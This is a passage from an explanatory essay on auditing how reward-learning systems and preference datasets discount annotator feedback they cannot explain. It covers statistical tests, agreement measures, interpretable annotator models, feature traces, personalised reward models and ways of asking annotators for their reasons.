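The survey had no categories for race or disability. Reporting of education rose from 22% to 47%, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted education as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts. They searched for papers that mention annotation prominently, so rates across the whole field may be lower. Researchers may have unpublished records, but an outsider could compare discount rates by age or gender for very few of these tasks.

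A questionnaire alone may not change this. The field's main conferences introduced a responsible research checklist in 2022, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that reporting improved substantially right afterward.

Some preference datasets don't even include an ID for each annotator. *From Efficiency to Equity* lists five prominent ones, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and OpenAI's WebGPT data. Without IDs, nobody can tell whether 40 discarded answers came from 40 people or from two.

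### Comparing discount rates

Suppose a system discards 64 of 800 inputs from group A and 40 of 200 from group B. A loses 8% of its feedback and B loses 20%. To see whether chance could explain the gap, take the overall discard rate, p = 104/1,000 = 0.104, and divide the gap by its standard error:

z = (0.20 − 0.08) / √(p(1 − p)(1/800 + 1/200)) = 0.12 / 0.024 ≈ 5

If the system really treated the two groups alike, a gap this large would turn up less than once in a million tries.

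That calculation treats the 1,000 inputs as independent, which may be badly wrong. Suppose B's inputs came from ten people who gave 20 each, and the system discarded everything from two of them and nothing from the other eight. The discard rate would still be 20%, but the evidence would concern only two people.

A permutation test, which Pandita and colleagues use for their measures of agreement, can deal with this. The auditor shuffles the group labels many times, keeping each person's inputs together, and counts how often the shuffled groups produce a result as extreme as the real one. If nearly all of A's discarded inputs also came from three of its 40 people, a shuffled group B would lose 20% or more of its inputs about a quarter of the time.

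Small groups are even harder to audit. If B had supplied only 20 inputs and lost four, its discard rate would again be 20%, but a group with a true rate of 8% would lose four or more out of 20 about 7% of the time. The data would be compatible with any true rate from roughly 8% to 42%. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 8% and 20%, an auditor would need roughly 60 to 90 independent inputs from B, depending on the test.

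When a system gives some feedback less weight instead of discarding it, the auditor can compare each group's share of the inputs with its share of the total weight. In the earlier example with ten annotators, the minority cast 30% of the votes but had about 10% of the weight.

### Is the discounted feedback stable?

B's higher discard rate would be reasonable if B's members clicked at random more often. To check this, the auditor shows people some of the items again and counts how often their answers match. If each question has two answers that people choose equally often, random clicking would match 50% of the time. A's discarded answers match 55% of the time and B's match 85%. With one repeat for each discarded answer, random clicking could easily explain A's result (z = 0.8) but not B's (z = 4.4).

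Suppose, as a rough model, that each answer is either a firm judgment, which always repeats, or a coin toss, which repeats half the time. The share of firm judgments is then twice the match rate, minus one.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 800 | 200 |
| Discarded | 64 (8%) | 40 (20%) |
| Discarded answers that match on repeat | 55% | 85% |
| Firm judgments among the discarded | about 6 | 28 |
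| Firm judgments lost, as a share of the group's inputs | 0.8% | 14% |
| Coin tosses removed, as a share of the group's inputs | 7.2% | 6% |

On this estimate, the system removes noise from both groups at about the same rate, and B's extra losses are all firm judgments. Real answers don't divide so neatly into noise and firm judgments, but B's discarded feedback looks structured. With only four discarded answers from B, the test would show little, because random clicking would make all four match one time in 16.

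If an auditor repeats a pair of responses in the same order, an annotator who always picks the one on the left looks perfectly consistent. Reversing the order exposes this habit, because the annotator then picks a different response the second time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) showed annotators the same pair in reverse order after a substantial delay, and their ratings moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. It also included pairs of identical responses to check that annotators noticed they were identical.

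The auditor should also repeat items from the feedback the system kept, because honest people are often less consistent than one might expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested models on only the "much better" comparisons, which is reasonable but also discounts mild preferences.

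In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeated a study of chatbot safety after four months, with 19 raters taking part both times. Eleven of the 19 contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. The average rater answered about 10,000 questions in each round, so ten contradictions are trivial, but 3,199 probably aren't.

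Auditors can also reword items and check whether the ratings change. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated a request to override a reactor's safety controls 100 out of 100 for harm and rated another request with the same meaning 0. Across prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. An objection that persists after rewording is less likely to be a reaction to one phrase. But if people in B are objecting to a coded insult, the new wording may remove the insult, and a change in their ratings would then suggest that they were rating carefully.

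### Is it shared within the group?

A stable answer could still be one person's quirk. To find out whether a group shares it, the auditor compares agreement within the group with agreement across groups. Pandita and colleagues use these measures:

- In-group agreement = 1 − D/E. D is how often two members of the group disagree about the same item, and E is how often they would disagree by chance, given how often people in the group use each answer.
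- Cross-group agreement uses the same formula, but each pair has one person from the group and one from outside it.
- The Group Association Index is in-group agreement divided by cross-group agreement. Above 1, members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

For the three careful minority annotators in the earlier example, in-group agreement is 0.81 and cross-group agreement is 0.36, so the index is about 2.2. Three people clicking at random would score about zero on both measures, so their index would be meaningless.

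Aroyo and colleagues explain why one measure isn't enough. Agreement among men and among women doesn't show that gender makes a difference, because the two groups may also agree with each other. In the study's data, women's ratings were very similar to each other and significantly different from men's.

The index can be high even when members of a group hardly agree with each other. In the ratings of YouTube comments that Pandita and colleagues analysed, Republican women had the highest index of any group, 1.43, but their in-group agreement was only 0.17, against 0.12 with everyone else. An audit should therefore report both agreement scores as well as their ratio.

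Overall agreement can also hide a concern that affects only a few items. The auditor should measure agreement separately on the kinds of item where the group loses the most feedback. The auditor should use one set of annotators to choose these items and another to measure agreement, because if the same annotators did both, the choice of items could create the pattern of agreement.

High agreement within a group doesn't show that its members share a value, because they may all have read the instructions in the same unintended way. Besides interviews, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning analysis, a method from psychological testing. It compares people from different groups who answer similarly overall and looks for questions they answer differently.

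### Looking for the missing concept

Suppose B's members give the same answer 85% of the time when asked again, but a model that uses all the learner's features predicts those answers little better than chance. Then the features probably leave something out. The most direct way to find it is to read the discounted feedback, with any comments, and ask the people who gave it for their reasons. But explanations take time to collect, and people can be wrong about their own reasons.

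Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, work from the labels instead. Their "annotator policy models" are short, readable sets of rules that reproduce one person's or one group's safety judgments:

1. GPT-4o goes through a safety dataset and lists words and phrases that bear on safety. After merging similar entries, the researchers had 483 concepts. They made a separate list for conversations, with entries for what the user and the chatbot do.
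2. Software marks which concepts are present in each text, without judging whether they make it unsafe.
3. For each annotator, a simple model learns which concepts or combinations of concepts lead to an "unsafe" label. If no rule applies, the text counts as safe.
4. The researchers compare two sets of rules and list those that appear in only one.

When five AI models served as the annotators, the rules predicted between 71% and 83% of their labels on new texts. In another test, GPT-4o edited texts to remove whatever had triggered a rule. After most of these edits, the annotator's label matched the one the rules predicted, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

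They then applied the method to people's ratings of chatbot replies in DICES-350, one of the datasets from the tests of spam filters. Some people's rules fired when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Those raters had misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rejecting a harmful claim. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues think the objection has merit and the policy was unclear. A filter based on agreement would penalise both kinds of rater equally, though only the first kind made a mistake.

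Groups also had distinct rules. In one conversation, a user claimed the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A rule combining false claims, kindness and a change of subject appeared in the Millennials' set but not in the older group's.

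To find what a majority vote erases, Oesterling and colleagues compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority label. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. The method explained fewer of the disagreements for women, white people, Generation Z and people with degrees. These were the largest groups in their categories, so they had more influence on the majority label.

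The method's rules can only make a text count as less safe, so it can't represent a group that finds the majority overcautious. Each group's rules come from a majority vote within the group, which can erase the views of a minority inside it. With many candidate rules and only 350 conversations, some rules may fit by chance, so an auditor should check them on conversations not used to fit them.

The biggest problem for this audit is that a language model wrote most of the concept list. If nobody who built the list has a particular concept, no rule can contain it, although the method may still find a combination of other concepts that roughly matches it. Poor predictions for people with stable answers would then be the more useful clue of a missing concept. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that annotators could propose concepts while they work.

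Once the auditor has a candidate concept, they can check who lacks it. Pandita and colleagues study vicarious annotation, in which people predict how members of another group would rate an item. They found that Independents predicted Republicans' views of what was offensive better than Democrats did. If the designers can predict in this way what B will object to, they understand the concern at least partly, and the system is probably giving it too little weight. If they can't, they may lack the concept too.

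### How well the model predicts each person

The first check on the trained model is to write pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected concept and see whether their scores differ. Another is to measure how well the model predicts each person's choices, including the choices that the system discarded. *From Efficiency to Equity* and Quaresmini and colleagues borrow measures of income inequality for this kind of comparison. Let aᵢ be the share of person i's choices that the model predicts correctly, n the number of people and ā the average of aᵢ:

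Gini = (the sum of |aᵢ − aⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2n²ā)

Atkinson = 1 − (the average of aᵢ^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)) / ā

The Gini index is zero if the model predicts everyone equally well, and it rises with the average gap between two people. In the Atkinson index, ε sets how much the lowest values count (the formula is slightly different when ε is 1). As ε grows without limit, the index approaches 1 − (lowest value)/ā.

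*From Efficiency to Equity* applies the indices to errors instead of accuracy. This changes the Gini figure a lot, and with the Atkinson index it shifts attention to the wrong people, because the lowest error belongs to the person the model serves best. The table uses the Atkinson index at its limit:

| Case | Gini, accuracy | Gini, errors | Atkinson, accuracy | Atkinson, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
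| Seven people predicted at 95%, three at 68% | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Nine at 80%, one at 95% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Nine at 80%, one at 50% | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

In the last case, the model predicts one person's answers no better than a coin toss. The Atkinson index detects this when applied to accuracy. When applied to errors, it gives this case a much lower inequality score than the case where one person gets unusually good predictions. Since a Gini of 0.07 and a Gini of 0.43 can describe the same ten people, an audit should also report the plain accuracy figures.

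Both indices leave things out:

- They ignore who the badly served people are. The Gini index is the same whether the three people at 68% share a background or have nothing in common.
- They are zero if the model predicts everyone equally badly.
- They mix the model's failures with people's own inconsistency. No model can predict a random clicker, so the auditor should compare each person's accuracy with how often they repeat their own answers.
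- They cover only the people in the calculation. Removing the three minority annotators would bring every index in the first row to zero.

Group averages can also hide unequal treatment within a group. Quaresmini and colleagues point out that two systems can treat groups equally on average while one of them serves some members of a group far worse than others.

Finally, the auditor can retrain the model with the discounted feedback restored and ask members of each group to compare the two versions. If the answers hardly change, the discounting may have done little harm by itself, and the cause of any problem is probably elsewhere, such as in the questions.

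### Planting a gap on purpose

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found a real problem. One way to check is to create a problem deliberately. The auditor picks a feature that matters to one group, confirms that the full model predicts that group well, removes the feature and retrains. The auditor then runs the usual discounting method on the same feedback as before and records whose feedback it now discards or misreads. For comparison, the auditor should repeat the test with a feature that matters equally to everyone. Bobu and colleagues did part of this test when they analysed the same pushes with and without the relevant feature, but they had no social groups to compare.

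Suppose one group always prefers the answer that doesn't talk down to them, and the auditor removes the feature for condescension. The model still has a feature for length. What happens next depends on how often the respectful answer is also the shorter one. The second column assumes a β of 1:

| Respectful answer is also shorter | Extra score the model gives the shorter answer | Choices predicted correctly | Correct when the respectful answer is longer |
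|---|---|---|---|
| In 50% of pairs | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| In 80% of pairs | 1.39 | 80% | 0% |
| In 95% of pairs | 2.94 | 95% | 0% |

In the first row, the group's choices look random, so a system that discounts unexplained feedback will probably discard them. Comparing discard rates can detect this. In the other rows, the model infers that the group likes short answers. It keeps their feedback, its confidence is high and its accuracy looks good, so neither the discard rates nor the inequality indices would reveal the problem. Only the pairs in which the respectful answer is longer expose the mistake. An audit therefore needs items that separate a suspected concern from whatever usually accompanies it, and auditors should ask some people whether they actually hold the preference the model inferred.

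Oesterling and colleagues ran a related test. They told GPT-4o to label texts as two annotators, "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The rules fitted to these labels correctly showed Alice objecting to drugs and Bob to weapons, so the method can recover a known difference when its list of concepts covers both subjects. Deleting the drug concepts and fitting Alice's rules again would be a planted-gap test.

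Removing a feature is easy when a model uses a list of named features, but much harder with an ordinary neural reward model. The auditor could delete every comparison in which condescension decided the choice, but the network may still represent condescension from its earlier training. If it does, the audit tests the effect of missing feedback rather than the effect of a missing concept.

It would help if the people running the audit didn't know which feature a colleague had removed. If they miss that gap, they could easily miss a real one. Finding it would be weaker evidence that they can find real gaps, because a colleague can only plant a gap that somebody has already thought of.

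### Groups that an audit can miss

Most institutions that run fairness audits lack complete demographic data, according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). Some institutions never collected it, and some people decline to give it. The paper proposes nine fields that every audit should report. It also warns that data may be missing more often for some groups than for others.

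Missing demographic data can reverse an audit's result. Suppose 30 of group B's 40 discarded inputs came from people who left the project before filling in the demographic form. B's recorded discard rate would be 10 out of 170, or 6%, and group A would appear to have the problem.

If nobody recorded who belongs to a group, the auditor can still sort the discounted feedback by content and look for clusters of people who object to the same things. This may reveal a shared concern without demographic labels, which helps because relevant experience doesn't always follow demographic lines. Díaz and colleagues make this point, citing a study in which people with ties to a Chicago community interpreted local Twitter posts very differently from trained graduate students in social work.

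Measuring how often the learner discards each group's feedback won't reveal a group that nobody recruited, because that group gave no feedback. To find missing groups, the auditor has to compare the annotators with the people who will use the system or be affected by its decisions, and then ask members of those groups to try it.

Overlapping groups need their own comparisons. In the YouTube data, Pandita and colleagues compared each group's most popular answers with everyone else's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Democrats scored 0.32 and women 0.41, but Democratic women scored only 0.09. Separate audits by party and by gender would have missed this. But each added overlap leaves fewer people in every group and more results to test. Pandita and colleagues report seven measures for 11 groups, or 77 results. At the usual 5% threshold, about four would look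 significant by chance alone unless the auditor corrects for multiple tests.

Small groups also raise the greatest privacy risks. One of the datasets that Prabhakaran and colleagues studied had a single non-binary annotator, so publishing a discount rate for non-binary people would have published that person's record. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against collecting sensitive details when they are unnecessary or unsafe to hold. Díaz and colleagues add that recruiting marginalised people just to fill a gap in the data can become "predatory inclusion", which takes from them without protecting or benefiting them.

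An independent auditor could keep the demographic records separate from the feedback, give the developer only combined figures, and publish nothing about groups below a minimum size. This would leave the smallest groups out of the published audit, so the auditor would need a way to raise their concerns privately with the developer, with their members' consent.

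## Ways of responding to feedback the learner cannot explain

A robot that can't explain a push can treat its low confidence as a reason to find out what the person wanted. The least demanding response is to let the person take over, as Zurek and colleagues and Milli and colleagues propose, but by itself this teaches the robot nothing. The other options ask people for more than the original push or click:

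| Response | What people have to do | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for comparisons | Choose between two options, perhaps ten times | Too little evidence about a feature the learner has |
| Ask for new demonstrations | Do the task again while attending to one feature | Too little evidence about a feature the learner has |
| Ask for feature traces | Work out what is missing and show it about ten times | A missing feature |
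| Model each annotator separately | Label enough items to reveal a personal pattern, perhaps 1,000 | Judgments that a majority vote would remove |
| Ask for the standpoint behind a judgment | Reflect on their own lives and disclose part of them | Judgments that developers have recorded but can't interpret |

### Teaching a robot a missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), a sequel to the work on β, the robot asks for "feature traces" when β falls below a threshold. The person gives a trace by moving the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. Someone who wants the cup kept away from a laptop would start with the arm above the laptop and lead it away until they were comfortable with the distance. They would repeat this in other directions and from other heights.

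A neural network learns to turn the raw state, such as the positions of the robot's joints and of nearby objects, into a feature value φ between 0 and 1. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model with feature values in place of scores:

P(s over s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

This is the modelled probability that position s has more of the feature than position s′. The training loss, which the network tries to make as small as possible, has two parts:

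L = −Σ log P(s over s′) − ½ Σ [log P(a over b) + log P(b over a)]

- The first sum covers every pair of positions within a trace, where s comes before s′. It gets smaller as the feature value falls along the trace.
- The second sum covers pairs of starting positions from different traces, and pairs of end positions. It is smallest when a and b have the same value, which puts all the traces on one scale. Otherwise one trace might run from 0.9 to 0.5 and another from 0.4 to 0.1.

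A few traces provide many comparisons because every pair of positions within a trace counts as one. Ten traces of 39 positions each provide 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 ties. The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, returns to the push it couldn't explain, and updates its weights, now that it can attribute the push to the new feature.

Bobu and colleagues compared learning from feature traces with training a neural network on full demonstrations of the task. The traces gave a more accurate reward with every amount of data the researchers tried, although the demonstrations contained more positions. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the later journal version, explains why demonstrations are harder to learn from. Someone who keeps a cup away from a laptop may also keep it upright or move it along a curve, and a flexible network can fit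 the demonstration using any of these. Feature traces add one concept at a time and identify which one the person means.

Twelve people then tried to teach features in a simulator, because the COVID-19 pandemic ruled out using the real arm. They practised on one feature and saw what the robot had learned, then gave ten traces for each of three others: distance from the table, from the laptop and from a person. Their features were far more accurate than untrained ones (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than the researchers' own (p = 0.096), though with 12 people there could still be a real gap. In the journal version, people could also teach every feature from scratch, and the advantage over demonstrations was less clear when novices taught in simulation.

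The participants were aged 18 to 30, 11 of them were men, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Outside a study, the person would have to work out what was missing. Bobu and colleagues think it fair to assume that people know what they were trying to correct, but acknowledge that someone may not know how to demonstrate a feature as abstract as comfort. Feature traces help people who have a concept that the robot lacks much more than they help somebody in Carmita Wood's position, who knows that something is wrong but not quite what.

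A taught feature also can't depend on anything the robot doesn't sense. Ngui and colleagues wanted an arm to avoid a laptop only while carrying an open cup. The network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* received no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Two of their own models, which did receive this information, had almost no error when the cup was closed. The researchers made all the traces themselves, so we don't know how well other people would do. The woman who nudges a spoon aside because turning her head hurts could have the same problem, since no number of traces would help if the robot couldn't sense which way she was facing.

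People whose concerns the designers missed have to do extra work. They have to stop and give ten traces, whereas one push is enough for a feature already on the list. The robot might repeatedly ask a person with a tremor for traces, because clumsy pushes also lower β. Designers could reduce the burden by sharing taught features between robots, so that the next person with the same concern would only have to push.

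### Questions about features the robot already has

Two studies from 2026 make a robot's questions easier to answer, but they mostly address a simpler problem than feedback the learner cannot explain. Both start with a list of features and look for the ones that people's demonstrations have left unclear.

Merker and colleagues measure how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If someone holds the cup at the same angle every time, they probably care about the angle. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup upright. The robot can't tell which, so it names the laptop and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. It learns from these using a high β for the laptop and a low β for everything else, and does the reverse with the original demonstrations.

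Twelve people tested this on a real arm. The robot either asked for demonstrations without explanation, first showed the path it would take, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured the change in reward on a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in their test set:

| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no explanation | −0.018 |
| Showed its path | −0.016 |
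| Named the feature | +0.021 |
| Named the feature, but learned without the separate βs | −0.017 |

The gain depended on the weighting, and when Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. In practice, though, the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to attend to. Naming the feature changed what people concentrated on, whereas people who had watched the robot's path often misjudged which feature it had trouble with. Naming the feature didn't reduce people's workload, however, and they were as likely to prefer seeing the path as hearing the explanation.

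In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) object that asking for more demonstrations puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to show the feature. Their robot instead shows people two simulated paths and asks which is better. To choose the paths, it keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair that should reduce its uncertainty most, which tends to differ on a neglected feature.

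Another 12 people tried this method with and without the corrected starting beliefs, and with and without being told which feature to focus on. After ten comparisons, each addition improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and the two worked best together. Naming the feature made the questions easier and lowered the workload, but it didn't significantly improve people's sense that they could express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113). One participant wasn't sure how much to favour the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. People rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 in the demonstration study. Overall workload was also lower than in that study, but not significantly.

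In both user studies, the researchers made sure that the robot asked about the right feature, so these studies tested the questions more than the diagnosis. Merker and colleagues warn that a wrong diagnosis carries over into what the robot learns.

Filtering out features before the robot asks anything can also exclude unusual concerns. In the simulations for the demonstration method, Merker and colleagues first had GPT-5.2 remove features that seemed irrelevant. They asked it which features a "typical human" would consider necessary and told it to reject any whose effect was unclear. They treated the arm's distance from an apple, among other features, as irrelevant. That is sensible for almost everyone, but the robot would never ask someone with a severe apple allergy about it.

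The comparison method could make things worse for this person, because it assumes that the apple's weight is near zero and that people attend only to the feature the robot names. If the robot asks them to focus on the laptop and they choose a path because it avoids the apple, the robot attributes their choice to the laptop.

A robot could use both approaches, asking for comparisons when a known feature is unclear and for feature traces when β is low under every goal. Merker and colleagues suggest that it could first ask whether a feature matters to the person at all. None of these studies let people answer "no, it's something else", which would let them tell the robot in a few words that its list of features was incomplete.

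### A separate output for each annotator

Developers with many annotators can learn more from existing labels by keeping each annotator's labels separate. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained a model with one output per annotator. A shared language model, BERT, turns each text into 768 numbers, and a small layer for each annotator uses those numbers to predict that person's label. Each person's labels train both their own layer and the shared model.

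They tested this on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Accuracy here is an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100:

| Model | F1 for predicting the majority label | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| One output per annotator, with a shared language model | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |
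| A completely separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |

Separate outputs therefore had little downside and even predicted the majority slightly better. They were also better than standard uncertainty measures at predicting where people would disagree. A platform could use these predictions to send contested posts to human moderators.

The method did less well on an emotion dataset labeled by 82 annotators, beating the majority-trained model on only two of six emotions. Twenty-nine annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels in the training data, and some had no examples of a rare emotion. When the researchers left out these 29 people, more than a third of the total, the method beat the majority-trained model on four of the six emotions, though most of the differences were small. The method therefore best preserves the judgments of annotators who labeled many examples.

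Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that developers could keep only the best-performing outputs. But they warn that choosing outputs just to predict the majority better could marginalise dissenters more than a majority vote does.

The developer must also choose how to combine the predictions from separate outputs. In the earlier example with ten annotators, a majority vote would still override the three minority outputs. But the developer could see this and choose another rule, such as sending an item for review whenever one group consistently finds it harmful. For datasets with thousands of annotators, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues propose one output for each cluster of people who label alike, which resembles NUTMEG's separate truth for each group.

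More recent work on "pluralistic alignment" tries to carry such disagreement through to a chatbot's answers. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works and distinguish three aims. Applied to the user who is struggling with a loss, they would be:

- Overton pluralism: the chatbot presents both religious and secular consolation.
- Steerable pluralism: it gives whichever kind the user has asked for.
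- Distributional pluralism: it gives each kind as often as people in a given population prefer it.

A model can nearly match the distribution of a group's answers and still leave out a minority's answer entirely. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group whose members split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model that gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The model misplaces only 10% of the probability, but it never gives the answer that 10% of the group prefers.

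### Personal reward models can share the same gap

Giving each user a personal reward model might seem to solve the problem, since nobody could be outvoted. But most users provide only a few comparisons. As Halpern and colleagues explain, personalised methods therefore place every user's reward in a shared low-dimensional space. *LoRe* (2025), for example, learns a small set of directions from everyone's comparisons and then gives each user their own weights on those directions. In the notation of *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), user u's reward for answer y to prompt x is:

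rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V wᵤ

Here e(x, y) is the list of numbers that a pretrained network produces for the prompt and answer, the columns of V are the shared directions, and wᵤ holds the user's weights. This multiplies out to w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ measures the answer along one direction. The robot arm used the same weighted sum, except that here the features come from data instead of a designer.

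For a new user, *LoRe* keeps V fixed and learns only the weights, so it can form any mixture of the existing directions but can't add a new one. Suppose V has directions for length and formality, and a new user wants answers that don't talk down to them. As in the audit with a planted gap, their choices would look either random or like a preference for short answers.

V could lack a direction for condescension because few people in the training data cared about it. Among 1,000 users, for example, 500 might care about length, 480 about formality and 20 about condescension. If they all care equally strongly and the model has room for only two directions, it will normally fit the data best by representing length and formality. A third direction would fix this example, but real users have many more concerns, and each extra direction adds a weight to estimate from a handful of choices. *Personalized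 Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when preference data can identify the directions that matter, and its subtitle refers to "the necessity and sufficiency of user diversity".

There is some evidence that personalisation works less well for minorities. *PAFO* (2026) reports that personalised reward models predicted minority users' preferences substantially less accurately than majority users'. On one benchmark, accuracy depended strongly on how well represented a user's preferences were in the data. The paper proposes training a specialist model for each preference group, so that the majority's data doesn't dilute a minority's.

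Other methods summarise a user's choices as a code, which the reward model combines with the answer it is scoring. According to *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a powerful reward model can learn to ignore the code, in which case an answer again gets the same score for every user. To prevent this, the paper's method pushes the code towards its mirror image when all of a user's preferences are reversed.

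These remedies help when a minority's preferences appear in the data but have too little influence, though they don't supply a concern that no comparison has captured. Wu and Bodhwani add that a direction that predicts choices well needn't correspond to any stable value or social group, so a developer can't assume that a model with more directions represents more groups.

### Asking where a judgment comes from

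A comparison records which answer someone preferred but not why. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) tested "reflexive annotating", in which annotators describe how their own position in society affects a judgment. They recruited 30 crowd workers aged 19 to 67 (14 men, 13 women and three non-binary people), of whom 17 were white and ten were Black. They interviewed five of the workers afterwards.

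The workers first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for beauty products. Finally, they highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each passage with relevant parts of their identity, and explained the connection.

The explanations revealed differences that a rating could hide. The beauty advertisement promised "the flawless fairness you truly deserve". One woman liked this phrase because she was unhappy with her skin, while another thought it implied that she wasn't pretty enough. Some people also reconsidered. One worker had called the job advertisement very fair, but then noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual people.

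People didn't always get their point across, even when they had space to explain. The same worker objected that luxury products exclude people on low incomes, but tagged the comment with gender, although class was on the list. Another highlighted the word "exclusive" without saying whether she approved of it. A third said in an interview that she hadn't mentioned her approval of a passage because it seemed obvious. Arzberger and colleagues also excluded two participants whose answers weren't in English, because they couldn't interpret them reliably. As a result, their study of overlooked perspectives left out those two people's views.

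Some workers found the task upsetting. One became emotional when he recalled childhood experiences, and another felt guilty about the advantages she'd had as a white person. Others wrote only a word or two. Arzberger and colleagues interpret this as a choice not to put in more effort, though such a choice is hard to distinguish from carelessness. They also warn that some answers were performative, and that a combination of personal details could identify a worker even without a name. The study had no comparison group and didn't train a model on the results, so we don't know whether reflection improved the judgments or whether a learner could use the explanations well.

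The workers took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, which comes to about £2.40 per text. At that price, explanations for all 104 discarded inputs in the audit example would cost about £250. The emotional demands and the loss of privacy are bigger obstacles than money, at least for a developer that asks selectively. But if the developer asks only the people whose feedback it was going to discard, those people have to justify opinions that everyone else can simply state. Asking a random sample of the other annotators the same questions would spread the work more fairly, and could also show how well the majority can explain its own answers.

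Asking for reasons does little to help people who can't yet name what is wrong. An annotator in Wood's position might just write "personal" again. Wood made progress by talking to women with similar experiences, so a developer could invite annotators who gave similar unexplained answers to talk to one another, and pay them for their time. None of these studies tried this. Some people would decline, as they can have good reasons to keep an experience private. If the developer discarded every unexplained answer, those people would have to disclose private experiences for their answers to count.

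### Spam and organised campaigns

A learner that takes unusual feedback seriously is also easier to manipulate. Random clicking is a smaller problem than organised campaigns, because repeated items can expose it. Members of a campaign can give stable, shared answers, the signs an auditor would use to tell a real concern from noise. They can also write convincing explanations, or have a language model write them.

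The rule for combining perspectives affects how much a campaign can gain. Wu and Bodhwani note that when a system gives every perspective equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence without anyone changing their mind. For example, three clusters of annotators each have a third of the weight, but if the members of one cluster answer differently enough from each other to form two, they control half. A developer can avoid this by weighting clusters by their share of the population, but small groups would then have little weight again, and the developer would need to know who the annotators are.

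*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* offers a partial safeguard because the robot adds a new feature with a weight of zero and only then learns how much it matters. For a system many people share, developers could separate these steps further. They could add a feature for condescension after a few people had taught it, but require evidence from a wider sample before giving it any weight. For a robot in one person's home, that person's feedback would usually be enough.

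With this arrangement, a false or useless suggestion would do little immediate harm. In the simulations by Milli and colleagues, unnecessary features also did much less damage than missing ones. But each added feature gives the learner one more thing it could mistake for the reason behind somebody's next push.
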